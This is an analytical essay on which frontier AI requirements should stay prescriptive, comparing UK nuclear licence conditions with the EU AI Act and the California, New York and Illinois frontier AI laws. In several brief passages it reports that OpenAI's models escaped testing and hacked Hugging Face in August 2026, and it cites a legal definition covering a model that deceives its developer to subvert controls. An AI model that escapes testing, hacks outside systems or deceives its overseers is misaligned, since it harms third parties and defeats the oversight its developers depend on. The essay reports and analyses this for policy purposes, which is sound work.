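# Which Frontier AI Requirements Should Stay Prescriptive in a Goal-Setting Regime

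## General duties, fixed rules and the AI laws that combine them

A goal-setting regime is regulation that states the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. Its central requirement is a general duty, a broad obligation such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. A prescriptive rule fixes a specific act, number, date or method in advance. Most goal-setting regimes contain both, including Britain's nuclear site licence. So do the laws that the European Union and three US states have written for frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Under these laws, a developer largely decides how to assess and manage severe risks from its models, but has much less freedom over when to report an accident, what to publish when it releases a model, or how long to keep certain papers. AI capabilities change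 faster than legislatures amend statutes, and a fixed rule that made sense when it passed may make little sense two years later, so the practical question is which of these rules will last.

### From a reasonable speed to a 70 mph limit

An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a general duty, and a 70 mph limit is a prescriptive rule. A driver under the general duty has to weigh the fog, the traffic and the state of the tyres, and anyone who wants to prove afterwards that she drove too fast has to weigh them again. With a limit, a camera can show whether she broke it. But the camera will also catch a driver doing 75 on an empty, dry motorway and miss one doing 68 in fog, which is one reason to keep an offence of careless driving alongside speed limits, as British law does. In that combination the limit is a fixed floor, meaning a prescriptive rule that everyone must meet whatever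 else they do under the general duty.

*Rules-based versus principles-based regulation* (Van den Brande, 2021), an informal essay by an economist at the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a spectrum from high-level principles to detailed rules. One of its examples, which falls between the two, comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act, then still a proposal. A large search engine would have to give certain other firms its click and query data, which is a specific act, but on terms that are fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, which is a matter of judgement.

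California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the same mixture inside a single clause. Under the law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework, its written policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models, must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The deadline is fixed, but there is some room to argue about what counts as "material" and much more about what the framework should contain. Calling a whole law prescriptive or goal-setting is therefore not very informative, because specificity can vary between requirements and even within one.

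### Adaptable duties and checkable rules

The main argument for general duties is that they still apply when circumstances change. Van den Brande points out that rules become outdated in a fast-moving market when harmful conduct appears that no rule covers, or when firms change their practices, sometimes to avoid the existing rules. For instance, a rule that lists the data a dominant firm must share with challengers stops helping them once competition depends on different data. Amending the rule takes time, and the regulator cannot prohibit the new conduct in the meantime. A general duty covers that conduct from the start. It also lets the firm choose the remedy, which is an advantage where the firm understands its product better than the regulator does.

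General duties can be slower and more expensive to enforce than prescriptive rules. With a prescriptive rule, the regulator has to show only that the firm did something forbidden or failed to do something required. With a general duty, it may have to show that the conduct had bad effects in that firm's particular circumstances. Firms also have trouble applying broad duties, as Van den Brande notes. Some read them laxly, while others hold back from useful things because they cannot tell whether the duty permits them. Competition law uses both approaches. European law prohibits price-fixing between competitors with very few exceptions, because it restricts competition and has no obvious benefit for consumers. Authorities judge mergers one at a time, because some reduce competition and others save costs that firms can pass on in lower prices.

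Frontier AI makes the choice harder because nobody yet knows much about which practices work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, call this an evidence dilemma, because governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Both approaches still need some prescription, because a duty to disclose is of little use until somebody specifies what a company must disclose, to whom and by when.

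In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The likely explanation is the statute's definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four branches require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only where this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators could have set a lower bar in 2025 but chose a narrow law, so the gap can't simply be blamed on the speed of the technology.

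The other difficulty is showing that a company has broken an open-ended duty. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is the group's reading of the law, not a ruling. An outside group could make the complaint because OpenAI had committed to publishing a particular kind of document. If the company had promised only to manage the risk responsibly, there would have been no missing document to point to.

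### Training compute and the companies in scope

To decide which companies count as frontier developers, legislators have so far relied mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. (FLOPS usually means operations per second.) All three state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years. The total includes both the original training run and later rounds of training that modify an existing model.

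The state laws define two terms more narrowly than ordinary usage does. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the weightier duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without being subject to them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) judged in August that only a few companies and models may currently meet both thresholds, but that the number could rise rapidly by 2030.

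### The four regimes

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models "with systemic risk", which broadly means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

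The Act states those duties in a few lines. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code and following it, or find another way to do so. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk meets them.

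SB 53 was meant to carry out the recommendations of an expert working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. The bill became law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

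New York and Illinois have enacted their laws, but the main duties have not yet begun. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original provisions with a text close to California's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026.

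Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538), large developers must register from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as sharing a core template.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Companies in scope | General duty | Main fixed rules beside it |
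|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | In force; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; under the Code, incident deadlines and periods for keeping records |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty needs revenue above $500 million as well | Write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework | Transparency report at each release; yearly framework review; incident reports within 15 days |
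| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California, for models with a link to New York; academic research at accredited universities is exempt | Same as California, with the framework "in detail" | Transparency report and yearly review; incident reports within 72 hours; registration every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; duties begin in 2027 and 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Same as California | Transparency report and yearly review; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly registration; yearly independent audit |

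Some of the general duties in the table are more demanding than others. A provider in the EU has to mitigate systemic risk, so the Commission can object that its measures are inadequate. The California and New York laws contain no equivalent duty. Both mention developers "taking due care", but only in the legislative findings that precede the operative text. They require a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, and the developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a capability as dangerous. New York requires the developer to describe how it "handles" each topic, while California uses the word "approaches". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, doubts that the difference is substantial and notes that neither law explicitly mandates any specific test.

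The three states therefore prescribe a procedure and let each company set the goal. A duty to follow one's own framework is enforceable, but it is weaker than a duty to keep risk acceptably low. A large developer that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. But a company can comply fully by following an undemanding framework, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. The Illinois auditor reports on compliance and internal controls but has no mandate to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A further bill in the New York State Senate would require the regulator to set minimum standards for developers'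 frameworks by 1 July 2028.

Other states may adopt this template, or the federal government may override it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But a December 2025 executive order set out to limit state AI laws that the White House considers onerous, and KPMG wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear whether the administration would challenge the three discussed here. In California and New York, a developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends this option to its whole Act, but only where the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits.

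## How the UK nuclear site licence mixes goals and fixed duties

Britain's nuclear site licence is a standard example of goal-setting regulation, but several of its conditions are prescriptive. No company may install or operate a nuclear power station in Great Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires ONR to attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and ONR typically attaches the same 36 conditions to each licence.

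The general duty comes from a different statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". On the usual reading, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The industry calls this ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The licence conditions apply alongside that duty, and breaching one is itself an offence.

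### Sorting the conditions

Most of the conditions name a subject and leave the method to the licensee, the company that holds the licence. They usually say that the licensee shall "make and implement adequate arrangements" for the subject, such as training or emergencies. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), 21 of the 36 conditions use those words or a close variant. Others are more specific, as *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* acknowledged when its publisher, the Health and Safety Executive, still issued the licences. The table gives five examples of each kind.

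| Kind | Condition | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7, incidents | Make adequate arrangements to notify, record, investigate and report incidents on the site |
| Goal | 10, training | Arrange suitable training for everyone responsible for operations that may affect safety |
| Goal | 11, emergencies | Make adequate arrangements for dealing with any accident or emergency |
| Goal | 14, safety documentation | Produce and assess safety cases, the documents that justify safety from design to decommissioning |
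| Goal | 15, periodic review | Review and reassess the safety cases periodically and systematically |
| Prescriptive | 5, consignments | Record the amount, type, packaging, recipient and date of all nuclear matter sent from the site |
| Prescriptive | 6, documents and records | Preserve required documents for 30 years, or another period that ONR approves |
| Prescriptive | 13, nuclear safety committee | Appoint at least seven members, have five at each meeting including an independent one, and send ONR a full record within 14 days |
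| Prescriptive | 16, site plans | Send ONR a plan of every building that might affect safety, and an amended one as soon as anything relevant changes |
| Prescriptive | 31, shutdown | Shut down any plant or process when ONR directs, and restart it only with ONR's consent |

Some conditions mix goals and fixed duties. Condition 6 requires "adequate arrangements", like the goal-setting conditions, but also specifies what they must achieve. Condition 13 fixes the size of the committee but leaves open what experience its members need, as long as they can advise the licensee authoritatively. It is also a little surprising that Condition 7, on incidents, sets a goal with no reporting deadline, since the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all include one.

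Every time limit and quantity in the 36 conditions concerns either record-keeping or the safety committee. Conditions that touch on engineering use words that call for judgement rather than specifying pressures, temperatures or thicknesses of concrete. Condition 27, for instance, forbids a licensee to operate a plant unless "suitable and sufficient" safety mechanisms are connected and in good working order.

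The prescriptive conditions mostly protect ONR's ability to see what is happening on a site and to intervene. They give it documents, a record of the advice the licensee received, and a way to stop a process. A few have a different purpose, such as Condition 26, which allows operations that may affect safety only under the control of suitably qualified people. But that is a rule about organisation, so unlike a maximum coolant temperature, it makes as much sense at a fuel factory as at a power station. The prescriptive conditions also support the flexible ones, because ONR could hardly judge whether a licensee's arrangements were adequate without records of how they had worked.

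British law fixes some physical quantities outside the licence. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 limit the dose from regulated activities to 20 millisieverts a year for a radiation worker and 1 for a member of the public. (A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.) These limits are minimum standards that prescribe a result. The licensee chooses the shielding, procedures and working hours that keep doses below the limits, and the general duty may require it to reduce doses further.

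### How one site's plans become binding

A vague condition can still produce a very exact obligation, because the licence gives ONR six powers over what the licensee does under it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021) describes them:

- A specification brings one of ONR's optional controls into play, for example by naming the part of a plan that the licensee must submit.
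- An approval freezes a plan, so that the licensee cannot change it without coming back to ONR.
- A consent allows an activity that the licensee may not begin without one.
- A direction orders a particular action, such as a shutdown.
- An agreement allows the licensee to proceed with a course of action that the two have settled.
- A notification calls for information, such as a safety case.

The maintenance conditions turn a general duty to maintain equipment into a date on which a particular reactor must shut down. Condition 28 requires "regular and systematic" examination and testing, and the licensee writes a schedule setting how often it will examine each plant. ONR can specify that part of the schedule needs its approval, and the licensee then cannot change that part without ONR's agreement. Condition 30 obliges the licensee to shut the plant down when the schedule requires it, unless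 ONR agrees to an extension. ONR normally specifies that the plant may not restart without its consent, which it gives only if an adequate safety case supports the restart.

The conditions don't set engineering limits, but these enter in the same way. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce a safety case for each operation that may affect safety, identifying the limits within which that operation is safe. Those limits become the site's operating rules, and the licensee must comply with them at all times. ONR can require approval of any of them. So the site has binding numerical limits, but the people who know the plant worked them out, and a different plant can have different ones.

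Safety frameworks for frontier AI partly resemble operating rules, since a company writes its own limits and is then legally bound by them. But a large developer in California can change its framework without anyone's approval if it publishes and justifies the change, while a nuclear licensee needs ONR's agreement before relaxing an approved operating rule.

ONR also uses hold points, stages that a project may not pass without ONR's permission. Typical hold points are the first structural concrete for a building that matters to safety, the arrival of nuclear fuel on the site, and the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a new reactor. Some lesser permissions are needed only because the licensee's own arrangements require them. For example, those arrangements may require ONR's agreement to the licensee's most safety-significant modifications. This lets ONR concentrate on the changes that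 could do serious harm and leaves the licensee to handle routine ones.

### The American route from detailed rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a panel the UK government appointed to review nuclear regulation, likened the British approach to Canada's in its August interim report. It contrasted both with the "prescriptive" approach of the United States and France, where the regulator requires a specific method.

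The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote its 1980 fire protection rule after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables serving several safety systems. The rule gave plants a short list of ways to keep one fire from disabling both a safety system and its backup. The options included separating the two sets of cables with a three-hour fire barrier, or with 20 feet of space free of combustible material plus fire detectors and automatic suppression. An inspector can check the 20-foot distance with a tape measure. But the rule applied the same dimensions to existing plants with many different layouts, and operators applied for many exemptions.

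From the 1990s the Commission moved towards rules that specify a result. Its maintenance rule, issued in 1991 and in effect since 1996, requires operators to set performance goals for important equipment and monitor whether it meets them. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely. This method estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Since 2004 plants have been allowed to follow a risk-based fire standard instead of the 1980 requirements. Many detailed rules remain, so the Taskforce's label is still partly right, though it fits the older American rules better than the newer ones.

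### How British guidance hardened

In Britain the Taskforce found a drift in the opposite direction, but it was not hostile to goal-setting. More than 100 responses to its call for evidence suggested that British regulation was generally effective and in some areas world-leading. Respondents praised the framework for adapting as technology and knowledge advance, and valued the regulators' expertise and independence. According to the interim report, the industry's safety record is consistently better than that of other high-hazard industries.

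The main complaint was that the system is slow, inefficient and expensive. The Taskforce thought that operators and regulators often applied ALARP without a clear end point, so there was always one more risk to reduce. Operators rarely pushed back because they feared delays or damage to their reputation. An unusually cautious measure at one site could then become "relevant good practice", the established standard inspectors use to judge the next site. The interim report called this a ratchet and said nobody was actively deciding to raise the standard.

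*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the Taskforce's final report (Fingleton, 2025), gives an example from the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese design. Some inspectors challenged the position of its spent fuel pool by citing a 30 cm lift limit from Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative discussed was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after considerable delay and expense. No licence condition contains the 30 cm limit. It had been sensible at Sizewell B, and guidance and habit turned it into something close to a rule for the Japanese design.

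ONR's numerical targets have had a similar history. One of them, for people outside a site during normal operation, combines two assumptions. The first is that a one-in-a-million chance of death per year is broadly acceptable. The second is that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of death, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. The target dose is therefore

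0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

That is a fiftieth of the legal limit for the public and less than a hundredth of what the average person receives anyway. ONR's guidance presents the figure as the point below which further scrutiny would be a poor use of inspectors' time, but according to Fingleton, operators and inspectors treat it as a target. A 2006 revision lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although risk estimates had barely changed.

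The review also criticises a rule that really is prescriptive. Government policy restricts where nuclear sites can be built according to the density of the surrounding population, using criteria based on older types of reactor. Fingleton argues that this has kept suitable new sites from being proposed. A rule like this is likely to become outdated because it depends on assumptions about a particular technology.

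The Taskforce's findings call for some caution. The government had asked for faster delivery and better value without a loss of safety, so the Taskforce was looking for unnecessary cost. It also chose not to cite the evidence behind its case studies directly, partly so that people would speak openly. This makes the case studies hard for outsiders to check. Some of the rigidity also came from the companies. One operator told the Taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing partly because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, argued for a more proportionate treatment of earthquake risk at a new facility and saved about £94 million. Fingleton notes that the phrase "make and implement adequate arrangements" should already give licensees this sort of flexibility, but that they seldom use it.

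His remedies would loosen the guidance but set a firmer threshold for acceptable risk. Regulators would rewrite their guidance so that nobody could mistake it for a set of requirements. The government would define a broadly acceptable level of risk, and regulators would treat any risk at or below it as low enough unless they had strong and compelling reasons not to. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and promised a "genuinely nonprescriptive" system, with revised guidance due in December 2026, but it left the legal dose limits unchanged.

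### Thirty-six sites and a specialist regulator

The nuclear model depends on circumstances that AI regulators do not share. When the Taskforce reported, Britain had 36 licensed sites, and ONR had more than 600 staff, many of them highly qualified specialists. ONR recovers about 95% of its costs from the companies it regulates. Its voluntary assessment of a new reactor design can take up to four years, and licensees usually review their safety cases every ten years. Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since Sizewell B in 1995.

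At that pace, ONR has time to understand a plant before it approves the plant's operating rules. A frontier AI developer may release several models in a year and keep modifying them after release, so a four-year assessment would outlast the product. Nuclear engineers can also roughly estimate how often many kinds of failure will occur, while AI developers have much less evidence for such estimates. The three state AI laws include nothing like the British system of approvals and consents, so no state regulator has to approve a developer's risk thresholds or consent to a release.

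Using the phrase "adequate arrangements" in an AI law would therefore reproduce only part of the system. Somebody has to judge what is adequate, and ONR can do so because its inspectors can understand and challenge a safety case. Even in the nuclear industry, Fingleton found, operators that lacked expertise relied too heavily on the regulator's guidance. Expertise in frontier AI is scarcer and mostly held by the companies, so every developer could quickly end up copying a new regulator's first worked example of an acceptable evaluation.

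## Tests for deciding whether a requirement should be fixed

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished prescriptive rules from general duties, which legal theorists usually call standards, by whether their practical meaning is worked out before or after companies act. Officials work out what a rule means in advance, so it usually costs more to create. A general duty costs more to apply, because each company has to interpret it when deciding how to act, and a regulator or court has to interpret it again when judging what the company did.

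A rule is more worthwhile the more often people will use it. Millions of people drive on motorways, and it would be wasteful for every driver and every court to work out a safe speed from scratch. A rule that companies can easily look up in advance is also more likely to shape their conduct, Kaplow argued, than a duty whose content becomes clear only later.

### When a rule pays for itself

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that a detailed rule on testing AI models costs 2,000,000 more to write than a general duty to test them adequately. The rule saves 50,000 each time a developer and the regulator would otherwise have to settle what "adequately" means, and this happens 10 times a year. The time the rule needs to recover its cost is

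2,000,000 ÷ (50,000 × 10) = 4 years.

So the rule has to stay valid for more than four years to be worth writing. If new models make it obsolete after two, it will have saved 1,000,000 and cost 2,000,000. The rule would take eight years to pay for itself at 5 decisions a year, but about two weeks at 1,000. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, and both favour the general duty.

Some rules cost much less to write than others. A legislature can choose a 15-day deadline without knowing how a model works. If choosing the deadline costs 50,000 and saves 5,000 per decision, it recovers its cost in one year at 10 decisions a year. Comparing costs this way can therefore justify both a fixed deadline and an open-ended duty to test models in the same statute.

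An outdated rule can do harm as well as stop being useful, and the calculation so far leaves that harm out. Companies may keep paying to comply with the rule, or the public may take compliance as evidence of safety when it no longer is. A rule can even work against its own purpose. Van den Brande's example is a blanket restriction on large platforms entering new markets, which could protect a powerful incumbent from the one firm able to challenge it.

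Suppose the testing rule fits perfectly in its first year, but poor fit costs 10,000 per decision in the second year and 10,000 more each year after that. With 10 decisions a year, the net saving falls from 500,000 in the first year by 100,000 a year, reaching zero in the sixth. The total never exceeds 1,500,000, so the rule never recovers its cost. With 20 decisions a year, it would recover its cost during the third year, but from the seventh year it would cost more than it saved, so someone would need to replace it before then.

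General duties also lead to mistakes when companies misread them or regulators misapply them, and a fair comparison has to count those mistakes. The calculation is harder when one mistake could cause a catastrophe, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm. It still helps identify what matters: how much work a rule takes to write, how often people will use it, how long it will fit, and how much harm it will do when it doesn't.

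A rule may fit poorly partly because it is too simple. Kaplow distinguished how detailed a law is from when officials decide its content. For example, the usual speed limit on French motorways is 130 km/h, but it falls to 110 in rain. This rule is more complicated than a single limit and fits the conditions better, but drivers can still know it in advance. So a regulator can sometimes add a distinction to a badly fitting rule instead of replacing it with a general duty.

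### Eight questions and three levels

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for making this choice in frontier AI, one requirement at a time. Four questions help set an upper limit on how specific the requirement should be, and four more help decide who should fill in the details.

| What it helps decide | Question | How the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
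| How specific | How well do people understand the risks? | If poorly, a specific rule may miss the danger or burden companies for no benefit |
| How specific | Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them? | Prescribe a behaviour only if it would actually help |
| How specific | How important is legal certainty? | The more it matters, the stronger the case for a specific rule |
| How specific | How well do companies' incentives match the regulatory aim? | If well, companies can have more freedom; if badly, they need specific rules or close oversight |
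| Who specifies | How much expertise and information does each body have? | A body that lacks them should generally not write detailed rules |
| Who specifies | How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that? | Frequent changes belong with a body that can make them easily |
| Who specifies | How well do each body's incentives match the regulatory aim? | A standards body dominated by industry may neglect harm to others; a regulator concerned only with accidents may neglect innovation |
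| Who specifies | Can higher bodies oversee lower ones? | Delegation is safer if the higher body can supervise the work or take it back |

The bodies work at three levels. Legislatures pass legislation, such as the EU AI Act. Government agencies issue regulation, which here means administrative rules made under legislation. Standards bodies write voluntary standards, which are optional technical specifications. Kaplow uses "standards" differently, to mean general duties. Requirements become more specific at each level down. For instance, a statute might require adequate cybersecurity, a regulation might list what a developer must protect, and a voluntary standard might describe the controls. Voluntary standards can still have legal effects. In the EU, a company that follows one from an officially appointed body is presumed to have complied with the law.

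Detailed requirements suit laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. US government guidance sorts the work into biosafety levels and specifies the precautions for each, including where to put handwashing sinks. People understand how infections spread and know that washing hands helps, so the answers to the first two questions favour detail. Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its own framework on this system, but it has much less evidence about which precautions are enough for a given model.

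For frontier AI, the questions about specificity lead to conflicting conclusions. Poorly understood risks favour a general duty, while badly aligned incentives may favour fixed rules. Schuett and colleagues give no formula for weighing one against the other. They also note that certainty isn't always a reason to choose rules, because a company may find it expensive to check its compliance with a long list of technical requirements. They call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and say they are uncertain about many of the exact positions it produces.

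### Where nine safety practices fall

They tried the framework on nine practices that the UK government listed in 2023, treating each as if it were a legal requirement. Their placements are below. "Responsible capability scaling" is an earlier name for what developers do under a safety framework. Developers set capability levels that call for extra precautions, test whether their models have reached those levels, and pause if the precautions are not ready.

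| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Who should fill in the details |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Rather abstract | Developers, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Rather abstract at all three levels | Mainly developers |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Quite specific | Regulators, with advice from companies and civil society |
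| Security controls, including protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, using national security expertise |
| Reporting structures for vulnerabilities | Relatively specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and companies do more for AI flaws |
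| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards fit, somewhat abstract elsewhere | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract, but more specific on access for outside researchers | Public AI safety institutes for priorities; researchers and companies for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for objectives; developers for techniques |
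| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | Mainly developers for now; standards bodies could recommend practices |

Under these tests, information reporting requirements should be specific because regulators already know roughly what to ask for. Many developers publish model cards, short documents describing a model and its limits, and agencies in other industries routinely collect information from companies. Developers also have a reason to say too little, since disclosure might reveal trade secrets, and a broad duty to be transparent would let them decide how much to disclose.

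The main difficulty with evaluations is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task when asked directly but succeed after better prompting, extra training or access to software tools. The best approach can differ a lot between models, and the developer usually knows its own model best. A test that officials prescribed without this knowledge could make a dangerous model look harmless. Schuett and colleagues therefore want even voluntary standards on evaluation to stay abstract for now.

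Security falls in between. Some attacks on AI systems are new, and nobody is sure which defences work against them, but national security agencies have long experience of protecting secrets from foreign governments. Experts have used this experience to draft fairly prescriptive guidelines for protecting model weights.

The recommendation for vulnerabilities splits an existing practice into two parts. Established software programmes reward outsiders who report flaws, protect them from legal action, and often let them publish a flaw after a set number of days. The prospect of publication encourages the company to fix the flaw quickly. With some AI flaws, such as a model that leaks sensitive training data, the developer may not know how to fix the problem, so publication on a fixed date could help attackers. A publication deadline that works well for ordinary software flaws could therefore do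 harm if a legislature extended it to AI flaws of this kind.

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois broadly follow this pattern. They fix reporting duties but largely let developers decide what goes in their safety frameworks. This doesn't show that the laws divide the requirements correctly, since a legislature may also leave a framework open because companies lobbied for that or because its members couldn't agree on what to put in it.

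### The assumptions in 2026

From these placements Schuett and colleagues drew a general recommendation. Governments should begin mostly with general duties, oversee companies closely, quickly build up their regulators, and move towards more specific rules as good practice emerges. The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
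- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

The assumptions about risks and practices still look sound. In 2024 the framework listed autonomous systems escaping human control among the more speculative dangers. By August 2026 OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked another company. In 2026 the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* still described a shortage of evidence about which safety practices work.

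Most people also agree that developers have most of the expertise. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group that wants stricter rules, accepts this. But ARI's mid-2026 paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, also asserts that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years. If so, the assumption about incentives is now easier to defend and has more serious consequences, since a flexible law relies on companies to use their freedom well.

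It is less clear that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Schuett and colleagues argue that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. This is plausible when a document has an obvious gap. But to judge an evaluation, the assessor has to know whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and Schuett and colleagues themselves say that this knowledge is mostly inside the companies. So judging an evaluation may be nearly as hard as prescribing one.

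The laws now in force provide little evidence of how well regulators can judge the safety measures companies choose. ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is a fair description of the American state laws, but the EU's AI Act does require providers to mitigate systemic risks. However, the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty only since August 2026.

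In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited Anthropic's deployment of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. This shows that a government can intervene quickly on particular models without a detailed rule, but it isn't evidence that officials had a good method for deciding which models were safe enough. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for such cases.

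Those interventions also cast doubt on the assumption that developers can handle uncertainty. That assumption was based on frontier models being built by only a handful of companies, with millions of customers and valuations in the billions. Such companies can afford excellent lawyers, but they may still be unable to plan a release if they cannot predict what would satisfy the government. By mid-2026 all three leading developers had published blueprints for federal legislation. They may have wanted predictability or a lenient law.

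Company size also matters. The revenue threshold in the three state laws makes it likely that the companies concerned can afford to interpret their duties. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue threshold, so a smaller company could face the same uncertainty with far fewer people to deal with it.

A company may also resolve uncertainty in its own favour. Van den Brande's warning about lax readings applies here, and ARI refers to allegations that developers have reinterpreted safety requirements they set for themselves. A large developer can do this more easily than a small one because it can afford to defend its reading, so the wealth of the companies under a general duty is not entirely reassuring for the public.

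### The case for more rules

The argument for more prescription begins with developers' incentives. Competition can push a developer to spend too little on safety, and other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. A developer that also decides what its legal duty means has an obvious reason to choose an interpretation that is cheap to follow. It can also exaggerate the cost of a safety measure, because the regulator has no easy way to check. A fixed rule removes some of the opportunities to do either.

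A regulator's weakness can be another reason to prefer rules. A small agency may be unable to win an argument with a frontier developer about whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, but it can tell whether a report arrived on time. Rules also give companies more certainty about how to comply and can speed up enforcement. Van den Brande notes that policymakers may reasonably accept some unintended effects to act faster against the most harmful conduct.

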